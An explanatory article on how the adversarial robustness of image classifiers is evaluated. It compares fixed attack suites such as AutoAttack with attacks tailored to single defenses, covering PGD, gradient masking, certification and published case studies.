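# Standard attack suites and tailored attacks as tests of adversarial robustness

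## What is a robustness claim, and what can an attack prove about it?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the concern to around 2013, when two research groups independently found that tiny, deliberate changes to an input could flip a classifier's decision. One of the groups named such an input an adversarial example. Attackers can target more than image classifiers. For example, a malware author wants a scanner to pass a malicious file, and a spammer wants a mail filter to pass spam.

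For most large networks, nobody can calculate robustness directly, so testers attack the model and count how often it fails. Some run a standard suite, a fixed set of attacks that they apply in the same way to every model. The best known is AutoAttack, a package of four attacks. Others design a tailored attack for a specific defense. A model can do well against a standard suite and still fail badly against a tailored attack, because the failure of some attacks doesn't prove that every attack would fail.

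### The terms of a claim

Our example is an image classifier, a neural network that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color pictures in ten classes. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, so the network takes in 3,072 numbers. It returns a score for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. Its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test pictures it classified correctly, was 87.3%.

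An adversarial example for this network is a test picture with a small added change that makes the network's answer wrong. Mądry and colleagues define "small" as a change of at most 8 to each color value, on a scale from 0 to 255. This limit is called the perturbation bound, written ε, and papers give it as 8/255 or roughly 0.031.

The bound belongs to a threat model, the statement of what the attacker wants, can do and knows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defense, because without one a claim is either impossible or trivial to refute. An attacker who may change every pixel value by more than half the scale can turn any picture into the same uniform gray, so no classifier can be robust to such an attacker. Fooling the CIFAR-10 network with changes of 20 reveals something useful about it but doesn't refute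 a claim made for changes of 8. The paper concedes that bounds of this kind match real threats poorly, but defends them by arguing that a model that fails under small pixel changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the changes they are allowed to make. A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and weights. A black-box attacker has neither, but may be able to submit pictures and see the scores or just the final label. Mądry and colleagues measured the difference on their network with a seven-step attack. Accuracy was 50.0% when they computed the attack on the network itself, and 64.2% when they computed it on an independently trained copy and applied the results to the original. When they instead used a network trained only on ordinary pictures to compute the attack, accuracy was 86.0%, hardly lower than with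 no attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming white-box access by default. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which is to assume that the opponent knows how the defense works and keep secret only something easily replaced, like a key.

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network classifies correctly both unchanged and under every change within ε. Testers also report an attack success rate, usually the share of initially correct pictures on which the attack works, so the two figures do not add up to 100%. The strongest attack that Mądry and colleagues ran left 45.8% of all test pictures correct, so it succeeded on about 48% of the pictures the network had initially classified correctly.

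A complete robustness claim specifies the data, the bound on the perturbation, the attacker's access and the accuracy that remains under attack. The top model on RobustBench's public CIFAR-10 leaderboard, from 2024, has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack.

### How an attack searches

The attacker's task is an optimization problem. They look for the change δ that makes the network as wrong as possible:

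$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; L(\theta,\; x+\delta,\; y)$$

Here x is the original picture, y is its true label, and θ is the network's weights, which the attacker cannot change. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network becomes less confident in the true label. The condition under "max" means no value in δ may exceed ε.

Trying every δ is hopeless. Even in whole steps from −8 to +8 there are 17 options for each of 3,072 values, so the number of candidates has more than 3,700 digits. Attackers use the gradient instead, which gives, for each color value, the direction in which a slight change would raise the loss. The basic method is projected gradient descent, or PGD (it climbs the loss, despite the name). It repeats one update:

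$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The picture after t steps is xᵗ, and ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each entry, so every color value moves up or down by the same step size α. The projection Π then moves any value more than ε from the original back within that bound. Mądry and colleagues used a step size of 2 and started from a random point within the bound. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε.

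Mądry and colleagues also used PGD to build the defense. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the network throughout training and teaches it the right label for each altered picture. When they trained a network on handwritten digits in the ordinary way, FGSM cut its accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4% with changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. An adversarially trained version was still 95.6% accurate under the same attack.

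### Why a failed attack proves so little

A successful attack proves that the network is not robust on that input, because anyone can check that the altered picture lies within ε of the original and that the network mislabels it. If an attack fails, we learn only that this search, with these settings, found no such picture. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a better attack may lower it.

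Mądry and colleagues saw this on the CIFAR-10 network, which scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. To see how far such figures would fall, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues released a network trained by the same approach and kept a public leaderboard of white-box attacks on it (*CIFAR10 Challenge*, 2017). They did the same for handwritten digits (*MNIST Challenge*, 2017).

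| Attack | Accuracy left, CIFAR-10 network (ε = 8 of 255) | Accuracy left, digit network (ε = 0.3 of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 55.55% | 96.36% |
| PGD, one run | 47.04% (20 steps) | 92.52% (100 steps) |
| PGD, repeated from random starts | 45.21% (10 starts) | 89.62% (50 starts) |
| Best attack on the leaderboard | 44.71% (August 2018) | 88.00% (August 2021) |

Each column of the table covers one network, so the values within it differ only because the attacks improved. After almost four years of public attempts on the digit network, the best attack was less than two points better than PGD with 50 restarts. For these adversarially trained networks, a careful generic attack came close to the best attack found, though their true robust accuracy may still be lower.

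When a tester estimates ordinary accuracy from a random sample, the estimate may be too high or too low, and a larger sample shrinks the error. When an attack misses adversarial examples, the measured robust accuracy can only be too high, and adding more test pictures does not correct this. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the gap between the model's true risk and the risk that the attack measures. A good score alone does not show whether few adversarial examples exist or whether the attack failed to find many that do.

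One remedy is to run several different attacks and count a picture as robust only if all of them fail. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) recommend this in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, and standard suites use the same idea. It gives a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy, but the true value may still be lower.

### Certificates bound the other side

Some methods give a lower bound on the true robust accuracy. Brau and colleagues define a certificate as a radius around an input within which the model's prediction provably cannot change. One way to get a certificate is to build a network whose scores cannot change faster than a known rate K as the input moves. If the highest class score exceeds the second highest by a margin m, the prediction cannot change within a straight-line distance of m/(K√2). Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model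 classifies correctly and that have a certificate of at least ε. It can be lower than the true robust accuracy because the method may fail to prove that a robust image is robust.

For small networks, the upper bound from attacks and the lower bound from certificates can meet. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, rewrote digit classifiers as systems of linear constraints with yes-or-no variables. For each test image, they had a solver search for an adversarial example or a proof that none exists. On one network with fewer than 5,000 units, at ε = 0.4, accuracy under PGD was 60.8%, and the best earlier certificates guaranteed 37.5%. The exact value was 51.0%, so PGD overstated robustness by almost ten percentage points. At ε = 0.1, on a network of the same design, it overstated robustness by less than a third of a point.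 Plain PGD can therefore be nearly exact or badly off on networks with the same architecture, depending on ε and how the network was trained.

Certificates can prove robustness claims, but exact certification is NP-complete for common networks, which in practice rules it out for large ones. Networks built for easy certification tend to be much less accurate. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, trained the same architecture on CIFAR-10 for ε = 8/255, once with adversarial training and once with CROWN-IBP, a method of training for certification. The adversarially trained version had 84.2% clean accuracy, and the CROWN-IBP version had 35.9%. A certificate also guarantees only that the prediction is stable, so a model that is confidently wrong about an image stays wrong throughout the radius. It applies only to the images that have been certified,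 not to new ones.

The two kinds of claim also require different evidence to refute. Jung and Szyller point out that one counterexample inside the certified radius refutes a certificate. A measured robust accuracy of 46% already allows for failures on 54% of pictures, so a critic has to show that the overall accuracy is lower, which a single new adversarial example doesn't do.

Even an accurate average can hide very weak cases. Jung and Szyller gave 1% of the training pictures a wrong label, trained the network adversarially, and then searched for small changes that would make it predict the original label. Among pictures whose wrong label the network had learned, they succeeded within 8/255 on 91.1%, compared with 36.8% for a conventional attack on ordinary pictures. They had picked pictures likely to sit close to a decision boundary, so the higher figure does not estimate the success rate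 on typical inputs. The result is still a reason to check which inputs make up an average when some failures are more serious than others.

### Gradient masking, and two ways around it

PGD relies on the gradient to find adversarial examples. Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist but the gradient does not point in a useful direction, so PGD can miss them. A defense can cause this, even unintentionally, by rounding its inputs, adding randomness, or passing the image through so many stages of computation that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

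To study how common this was, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined the nine defenses that claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof and were accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking that results from how the defense is built, which the three researchers called obfuscated gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially, each under the threat model its designers had set. (One of the seven was a method for detecting adversarial examples that its designers had not proposed as a defense.) The other two were forms of adversarial training, one of them the method of Mądry and colleagues, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness of either below what its designers had reported.

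Two techniques from Athalye and colleagues have since become standard tools. The first, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), handles components that have no usable gradient. The attacker runs the picture through the real defense but replaces those components with smooth approximations when computing the gradient. For example, the thermometer encoding defense replaced each color value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000 and a small change in color usually left the row unchanged. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and measured 80% accuracy at ε = 0.031 against an attack they had devised for the purpose. Athalye and colleagues replaced each abrupt jump from zero to one with a gradual ramp, for the gradient computation only, and accuracy fell to 30%.

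Expectation over transformation (EOT) is a way to attack defenses that use randomness. If a defense alters the picture at random before classifying it, a gradient computed for one random draw is a poor guide to the next. The attacker therefore computes the gradient for many draws and follows the average. One of the ICLR defenses resized and padded each picture at random. Its designers' best attack left 32.8% accuracy, and they had dismissed an attack over more of the random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce accuracy to 0.0%, even when they counted a success only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

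Masking often leaves traces in the results. White-box attacks should succeed more often than black-box ones, and attacks that take many small steps should succeed more often than those that take a single large one. If either order is reversed, the attack that should have done better is probably stuck. The original results for thermometer encoding showed the first reversal, with adversarial examples transferred from another network cutting accuracy to 67% while the white-box attack left it at 80%. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues shows the expected order in both comparisons.

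Uesato and colleagues reached similar conclusions with an attack that needs no gradient from the model and instead estimates it by comparing the model's outputs on pairs of slightly different pictures. The attack cut the accuracy of PixelDefend, a defense that tries to clean a picture before classifying it, from 75% to below 10%. Athalye and colleagues had already reduced it to 9% with BPDA. Because such different methods gave similar results, it is hard to attribute the 2018 failures to a peculiarity of one attack.

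### Fixed suites and tailored attacks

Athalye and colleagues concluded from these cases that an attacker must construct a tailored attack, usually called an adaptive attack in the literature, after the defense is completely specified. The attacker uses knowledge of that defense and is limited only by the threat model. If the designers then change the defense, the attacker has to reconsider the attack. A fixed suite therefore cannot be adaptive for any defense newer than the suite.

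Carlini and colleagues argue for tailoring attacks to the defense being tested. Researchers developed and tuned every existing attack against existing defenses, so there is a good chance that it will work poorly on a new one. They consider an evaluation without such adaptive attacks to be "of very limited utility". A real attacker will study the particular system they want to get past. The defender also has the heavier burden of showing that no attack works, since an attacker needs only one that does.

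The case for a fixed suite starts from how people test defenses in practice. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) observed that even researchers who tried to follow the guidelines of Carlini and colleagues could end up with a poor evaluation. They blamed the lack of a protocol that works without fresh tuning for each defense. They proposed AutoAttack, which has no settings to choose, takes relatively little compute and does not depend on who runs it. They said it should be a minimum test for any new defense, not the ultimate attack, so supporters of fixed suites and supporters of tailored attacks disagree less than it can seem.

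Researchers still disagree about how much each kind of result shows. Two scores from the same suite are comparable only if the suite overestimates both models' robustness by about the same amount, and masking breaks this condition. The thermometer network scored 80% and a plain adversarially trained one scored 47%, yet the second was more robust. Tailored attacks can also miss weaknesses. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen further defenses, and the designers of almost all of them had already tried adaptive attacks and found nothing. A tailored attack that fails also gives only an upper bound on robustness, and how tight that bound is depends on the skill and patience of whoever designed the attack.

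## How does AutoAttack work, and what did it correct?

A generic attack's strength can depend on the skill and patience of the person choosing its settings. PGD's main settings are the step size, the number of steps and the number of random starting points. In 2018, many papers proposing a defense relied on the defaults. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) showed in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* that this could make a weak defense look strong. They tested logit squeezing, a defense that discourages a network from producing large logits, the raw class scores that it converts into probabilities. Under PGD's default settings, a digit classifier trained this way was 70.6% accurate. With a larger step size and 200 steps instead of 40, accuracy fell to 39.0%. When they repeated that attack from 10,000 random starting points, it fell to 5.0%.

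The same changes lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained network only from 95.2% to 88.0%. The default settings had overstated one defense's accuracy by at least 65 points and the other's by at least 7, so the comparison between them was also misleading. Mosbach and colleagues recommended searching over PGD's settings for each model and restarting many times. This takes a lot of computation, and the result still depends on how thoroughly each designer searches.

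Croce and Hein wanted a test that needs no such search. They traced the failures to PGD's fixed step size, the loss function most people used with it, and the habit of running only PGD. AutoAttack contains two improved versions of PGD, each with a different loss, and two attacks that work on other principles.

### Auto-PGD: a step size that adjusts itself

With a large step size, PGD moves quickly through the allowed changes but overshoots good points, while with a small one it climbs the loss more steadily but stays close to where it began. Croce and Hein found that for most fixed step sizes the loss leveled off after a few iterations, so an attack run for a thousand steps is not necessarily strong. Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with large steps and shortens them when progress slows.

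Each iteration has two parts:

$$z^{(k+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(k)} + \eta^{(k)}\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla f(x^{(k)})\right)\right)$$

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,(z^{(k+1)} - x^{(k)}) + (1-\alpha)\,(x^{(k)} - x^{(k-1)})\right)$$

The first line is an ordinary PGD step of size η on the loss f. The second line adds momentum. With α = 0.75, the image moves by three quarters of the new step plus one quarter of its previous move, which damps sudden changes of direction while the steps are large.

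The step size starts at 2ε, the full width of the allowed range. For ε = 8 that is 16, eight times the step that Mądry and colleagues used. The algorithm then reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 iterations, these fall after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint it halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
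- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss found so far has not improved since then.

Between iterations 22 and 41, for example, at least 15 of the 19 steps must raise the loss to avoid triggering the first condition. The second condition catches an attack that makes no overall progress because occasional large drops cancel its many small gains. After halving the step size, Auto-PGD resumes from the picture with the highest loss so far. Three halvings bring the step size down to 2. The long early intervals give the attack time to explore, and the short later ones let it refine the best point it has found.

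Auto-PGD still lets the user set the number of iterations, but AutoAttack fixes it at 100. Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 networks. With the usual loss, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy further than the best of the six on 32 networks. This comparison is demanding because a tester would not know in advance which of the six to choose. Auto-PGD did worse mainly on networks where PGD worked best with an extreme step size of 2ε. Croce and Hein suspect that these defenses mask their gradients, and that PGD with such large steps succeeds because it behaves like a random search.

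### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the true class. If z₁, z₂ and so on are the logits, the probability of class i is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

and the gradient of the loss for true class y is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i$$

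When the network is almost certain of the true class, p_y is close to 1 and every other probability is close to 0, so all the weights in this sum shrink toward zero. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so weights below a certain size round to exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD has no direction to move in.

A designer can cause this without making the network any more robust. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves every answer unchanged, because the highest score is still the highest. But suppose the original logits are (5, 3, 1), with the true class first:

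| | Logits (5, 3, 1) | Logits (500, 300, 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true class | 0.867 | 1, after rounding |
| Weights in the cross-entropy gradient | −0.133, 0.117, 0.016 | 0, 0, 0, after rounding |
| DLR loss | −0.5 | −0.5 |

In the second column, the probability of the runner-up is e⁻²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁸⁷. The usual single-precision format cannot represent positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵.

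The last row shows the replacement that Croce and Hein devised, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here π₁ and π₃ are the classes with the highest and third-highest logits. The numerator is the true class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant, or adding a constant to all of them, does not change the loss. For (5, 3, 1) the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and for (500, 300, 100) it is −200/400 = −0.5. The loss is positive only if the network misclassifies the input. If the attack moves the logits to (4, 5, 1), the loss becomes 0.25.

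An older loss by Carlini and Wagner uses only the numerator, so it avoids the exponentials but still grows with the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein compared the two losses. Attacks using the older loss left some networks with up to 21 percentage points more accuracy than attacks using the newer one, and were never stronger by more than 5 points.

AutoAttack uses a targeted version of DLR, which pushes the image toward one chosen wrong class t. The numerator becomes the true class's logit minus the logit of t, and the denominator becomes the highest logit minus the average of the third and fourth highest.

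The denominator has to change because the target may be the class with the third-highest score. In that case, while the network is still right, the old denominator would equal the numerator, and the loss would stay at −1 whatever the attack did. The new denominator needs at least four classes. AutoAttack makes nine runs, one for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original picture. These include every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but fewer than 1% of them on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

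Targeting specific classes made the attack much stronger against some networks. One defense kept 48.41% accuracy under untargeted Auto-PGD with the DLR loss and five random starts, but 35.93% under the nine targeted runs. The first release of the suite used untargeted versions. *AutoAttack* (Croce and Hein, 2020), the code's documentation, dates the change to August 2020, so earlier scores come from a slightly different test.

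### Two attacks of other kinds

PGD looks for any adversarial example within ε. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, instead look for the smallest change that makes the network wrong. Their attack, FAB, uses the gradients of the logits to estimate where the boundary between two classes lies. For limits on each pixel value, the estimated distance from the current picture x to the boundary between the true class c and a target class t is

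$$d = \frac{|f_t(x) - f_c(x)|}{\|\nabla f_t(x) - \nabla f_c(x)\|_1}$$

where f gives the logits and the denominator adds up the absolute values of the gradient difference. If the true class leads by 2 and the denominator is 100, the boundary is about 0.02 away, or 5/255. Multiplying the logits by 100 turns this into 200/10,000, which is the same distance.

FAB then finds two points on the estimated boundary, the one closest to the current picture and the one closest to the original. It moves to a weighted average of the two, usually going slightly past the boundary. Whenever the network misclassifies the picture, FAB saves it, moves 10% of the way back toward the original and continues from there. Repeating these steps follows the boundary toward smaller changes. A short search along the line to the original picture then makes the final change smaller still. The attack succeeds if the remaining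 change is no larger than ε, so a single run gives the robust accuracy for every ε.

A network published by Pang and colleagues shows why the scale of the logits matters. They trained it on CIFAR-10 with a new loss function and without adversarial training, and claimed 31.4% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255. Its accuracy under PGD on the cross-entropy loss was 90.2%. When Croce and Hein divided the logits by a million, accuracy under the same attack fell to 12.9%, and a larger step size reduced it to 2.5%. FAB reduced the original network's accuracy to 0.3% without rescaling or tuning.

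FAB needs gradients, but the fourth component, *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), is a random search that uses only the network's scores. It begins by covering the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each raising or lowering every color channel by ε. At each iteration it picks a square at a random position and randomly sets the change in each color channel there to +ε or −ε. It keeps the new square only if the true class's lead over the highest-scoring other class shrinks. The squares get smaller on a fixed schedule, from 29 pixels wide to 4 over 5,000 queries with AutoAttack's settings and a CIFAR-10 picture.

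The shape matters because image networks usually begin with small square filters, and a solid square of changed pixels completely fills more of these filters than any other shape of the same area. On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and colleagues needed an average of 73 queries with squares and 339 when they scattered the same number of changed pixels at random.

Square Attack also works where masking stops PGD. On the digit classifier with logit squeezing, a single run with up to 20,000 queries left 2.6% accuracy, compared with 5.0% for PGD with 10,000 restarts. Andriushchenko and colleagues also attacked the adversarially trained digit network of Mądry and colleagues under a limit on straight-line distance, which the network had not been trained for. Square Attack left 2.4% accuracy, compared with 36.0% for PGD with 100 restarts.

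### Counting the worst case for each picture

AutoAttack counts a picture as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Suppose one attack breaks pictures 1 to 4 out of ten, and another breaks pictures 3 to 7. Alone, the first leaves 60% accuracy and the second leaves 50%. Together they break pictures 1 to 7 and leave 30%, so reporting only the stronger attack would overstate the accuracy by 20 points.

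This way of counting is valid because the threat model lets the attacker choose a different method for each picture. It also saves time, because the suite runs each attack only on the pictures that survived the earlier ones. A picture that survives every attack requires about 9,700 forward and backward passes through the network, and Square Attack uses more than half of them.

The table shows how much the components' results can differ, using five of the networks that Croce and Hein tested. It gives the percentage of test pictures still classified correctly. Besides the networks of Mądry and colleagues and of Pang and colleagues, it includes one that Wang and Zhang trained with a variant of adversarial training, one that uses a defense called k-winners-take-all, which makes the network's output jump abruptly, and a digit classifier that Jang and colleagues trained against a learned attacker.

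| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB, targeted | Square Attack | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Wang and Zhang, CIFAR-10 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 | 66.9 |
| Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
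| Jang and colleagues, digits | 94.05 | 93.56 | 94.74 | 88.00 | 87.99 | 94.61 |

On the network of Pang and colleagues, one version of Auto-PGD left accuracy at 89.48% and another reduced it to zero. Both used the same step-size rule, so most of the gap comes from the loss and the use of targets. A tester who had run only the first would have reported that the network was among the most robust in the world. On the k-winners-take-all network, FAB left accuracy at its clean level of 79.28%, and the gradient-free attack lowered it the most. Combining the attacks mattered most for Wang and Zhang's network, where accuracy was about two percentage points lower under all four than under the best single attack.

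### What the 2020 evaluation changed

Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic networks, most of them from recent conference papers. For all but one, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the designers had published. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for 8. For the exception, accuracy was 52.84% under AutoAttack and 52.81% under the designers' own attack, which used 180 restarts and needed much more computation.

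The corrections also changed the ranking. One defense with a published robust accuracy of 68.7% had appeared to beat another at 62.5%. Under AutoAttack, the first fell to 36.45% and the second only to 59.53%. Several networks presented as advances were less robust than the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues, which scored 44.04%. The most robust defenses were variations on adversarial training, often using extra training data.

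On the public leaderboard for that older network, an attack added in August 2018 left 44.71% accuracy, slightly more than AutoAttack did. On the digit network of Mądry and colleagues, AutoAttack left 88.50%, half a percentage point more than the best public attack. AutoAttack did about as well as these specialized attacks without any tuning, but neither network masks its gradients much, so the result does not extend to defenses that do.

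Croce and Hein changed the suite for defenses that use randomness. They averaged 20 gradients at each step, a technique called EOT, and ran Auto-PGD without targets. They left out FAB for most of these networks because it stops so close to the decision boundary that a small random variation can restore the right answer. Square Attack accepted a new square only if it helped on average over 20 evaluations. In all nine tests of randomized defenses, the measured accuracy was lower than the published figure, by more than 10 points in seven tests and more than 25 in three. The largest correction was from 47.6% to 9.92%.

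Cross-entropy did best in these tests, even though it is the loss that fails when logits are large. It keeps lowering the network's confidence in the true class after the first wrong answer, so the picture is more likely to stay misclassified on the next random draw. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAttackFix*, a modified version of the code, also point out that AutoAttack judges each picture by a single evaluation. One unlucky draw can register as a success, although the network may classify the same picture correctly on the next draw. In their 2020 tests, Croce and Hein evaluated each candidate five times and kept the one that fooled the network most often.

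Later papers overstated robustness less, at least by AutoAttack's measure. The list that Croce and Hein kept until RobustBench took over includes about a dozen CIFAR-10 networks whose published accuracy is within 0.1 points of AutoAttack's. Their designers had probably run AutoAttack themselves, so this agreement is not independent evidence that the figures are right. There were exceptions, including a 2020 defense whose published accuracy of 71.22% fell to 1.35% under AutoAttack. The suite remains in common use, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks.

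Croce and Hein called AutoAttack only a minimal test, and one of their results shows why. On the k-winners-take-all network, they doubled Square Attack's limit to 10,000 queries and ran it from ten random starts. Accuracy fell from 20.44% to 8.0%, measured on 500 images. Fixed settings make scores comparable and the amount of computation predictable, but the suite also stops at the same point on a network where a longer attack would lower the measured accuracy further.

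### Which components do the work?

When the four components were run separately on the 49 networks, Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss reduced accuracy below the published figure on 45, targeted FAB on 39, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy on 21, and Square Attack on 17, including all nine digit networks. The targeted DLR version was also the most dependable. It was never more than 12 points behind the best single attack, while the cross-entropy version was 89 points behind on the network of Pang and colleagues.

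*Less Is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) measured what each attack adds when the suite runs in its normal order. The tests used 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and four networks, three adversarially trained and one with the k-winners-take-all defense. The table compares one of the adversarially trained networks with the k-winners-take-all network at ε = 8/255. Success is the share of all the images for which the attacks had found an adversarial example by that stage.

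| Attacks run so far | Success, adversarially trained network | Passes per picture | Total time | Success, k-winners-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 28.6% | 196 | 74 s | 64.3% |
| + Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 32.2% | 1,440 | 556 s | 75.6% |
| + FAB, targeted | 32.2% | 3,290 | 1,258 s | 75.6% |
| + Square Attack | 32.2% | 6,683 | 2,449 s | 86.5% |

On the adversarially trained network, the last two attacks took more than three quarters of the time and found nothing new. On the other two networks of this kind, they added at most 0.1 points of success. On the k-winners-take-all network, Square Attack added almost 11 points. Melis and colleagues recommend running only the two versions of Auto-PGD on standard robust models, and the full suite when a tester suspects gradient masking.

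That advice makes sense for a developer who tests many similar networks during training. It is riskier for an evaluator who receives an unfamiliar defense. One of the main signs of gradient masking is that Square Attack succeeds where the gradient attacks fail, so the evaluator would have to suspect masking before running the attack that reveals it. The digit networks of 2020 also give reason for caution. On the one trained by Jang and colleagues, accuracy stayed above 93% under each version of Auto-PGD alone but fell to 88.00% under Square Attack. Melis and colleagues tested only CIFAR-10 and note that their findings may not carry over to other data.

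The order of the attacks also affects how many successes are credited to each one. FAB runs only on the pictures that both versions of Auto-PGD have failed to break, so its zero in the table means it was redundant on these networks, not weak. Used alone in 2020, it had exposed overstated figures on 39 of the 49. The study also found that EOT changed the success rate very little, but all four networks tested were deterministic, and EOT is designed to handle randomness.

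## How is an attack tailored to a single defense?

A tailored attack starts with the paper and code of one defense. Tramèr and colleagues wanted to teach people how to design such attacks, because earlier papers had usually presented only the final, successful attack and left out the reasoning and failed attempts. They successfully attacked thirteen defenses accepted at leading machine learning conferences, and for each one they wrote down what they had suspected on first reading, what they tried and what went wrong.

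### From suspicion to attack

For each defense, they first read the paper for reasons its evaluation might have missed something, then studied the code. They formed hypotheses about what a successful attack would need, wrote a loss for the attack to maximize, and chose a method for maximizing it. If the attack failed, they looked at how and revised the loss or the method.

The attack on a 2019 defense called Error Correcting Codes involved every step of this process. The defense trains a group of yes-or-no classifiers and gives each class a code word of zeros and ones. It picks the class whose code word best fits the classifiers' answers. Its designers reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, and nearly 40% at ε = 0.5. The second figure made Tramèr and colleagues suspicious because changes that large can turn every picture gray, so the designers' attack had to be failing.

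Tramèr's team found the cause in the code. The defense squeezed each classifier's output into the range from 0 to 1, took a logarithm and converted the results into probabilities, and the attack's loss then took another logarithm. Rounding errors in these steps ruined the gradients. The team removed the squeezing step and the first logarithm from the copy they attacked, and replaced the cross-entropy loss with Carlini and Wagner's older one. Accuracy fell below 20%. They then aimed at each of the nine wrong classes in turn, ran each attempt from five random starts, and counted an attempt as a success if any step of it fooled the defense. These changes brought accuracy below 5%.

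### What the successful attacks had in common

Tramèr and colleagues sorted their methods into six themes, with a general preference for simple attacks because they are easier to diagnose when they fail. For example, the detector in Turning a Weakness into a Strength accepts a picture only if random noise barely changes the prediction but an attack can change it within a few steps. Its designers had tested it with a four-term loss, in which two terms had no usable gradient. Tramèr's team instead made a high-confidence adversarial example and ran a binary search along the line between it and the original picture to find a point that passed both checks. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector flagged none of the adversarial examples.

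Tramèr's team attacked the whole defense where they could. Mixup Inference blends each picture with random other pictures and averages the network's answers. Its designers had tested it by averaging several adversarial examples computed without the blending. Tramèr's team included the blending in the attack and averaged the gradient over many blends at every step. Accuracy fell from about 57% to 43.9%, close to the same network's 42.5% without the defense.

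Some defenses have too many parts to attack at once, so the attackers looked for the part that mattered. One classifier, built on a generative model, scores each class with four terms, only one of which varied much between classes. Running PGD on that term alone cut the classifier's accuracy below 5%, and the defense's separate detection step caught only about 10% of the altered CIFAR-10 images.

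Two themes concern the loss, which should suit the way the defense makes its decision so that the attack can optimize it easily. For example, the network of Pang and colleagues assigns each class a target point and chooses the class whose point is nearest to its output. One version of Auto-PGD left the network's accuracy at 89.48%, but an attack that pushed the output directly toward the point of a wrong class reduced it to under 0.5%.

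The loss should also be consistent, meaning that a higher value always means a stronger attack. Asymmetrical Adversarial Training uses one detector network for each of ten classes, and in one version it picks the class whose detector gives the highest score. The paper's own attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. But this loss also goes up when all ten scores rise by the same amount, which leaves the predicted class unchanged, so even a perfect optimizer could maximize the loss without fooling the classifier. Tramèr's team instead maximized how far the score of one chosen wrong class exceeded the scores of all the other classes, and accuracy fell from 55% to 37%.

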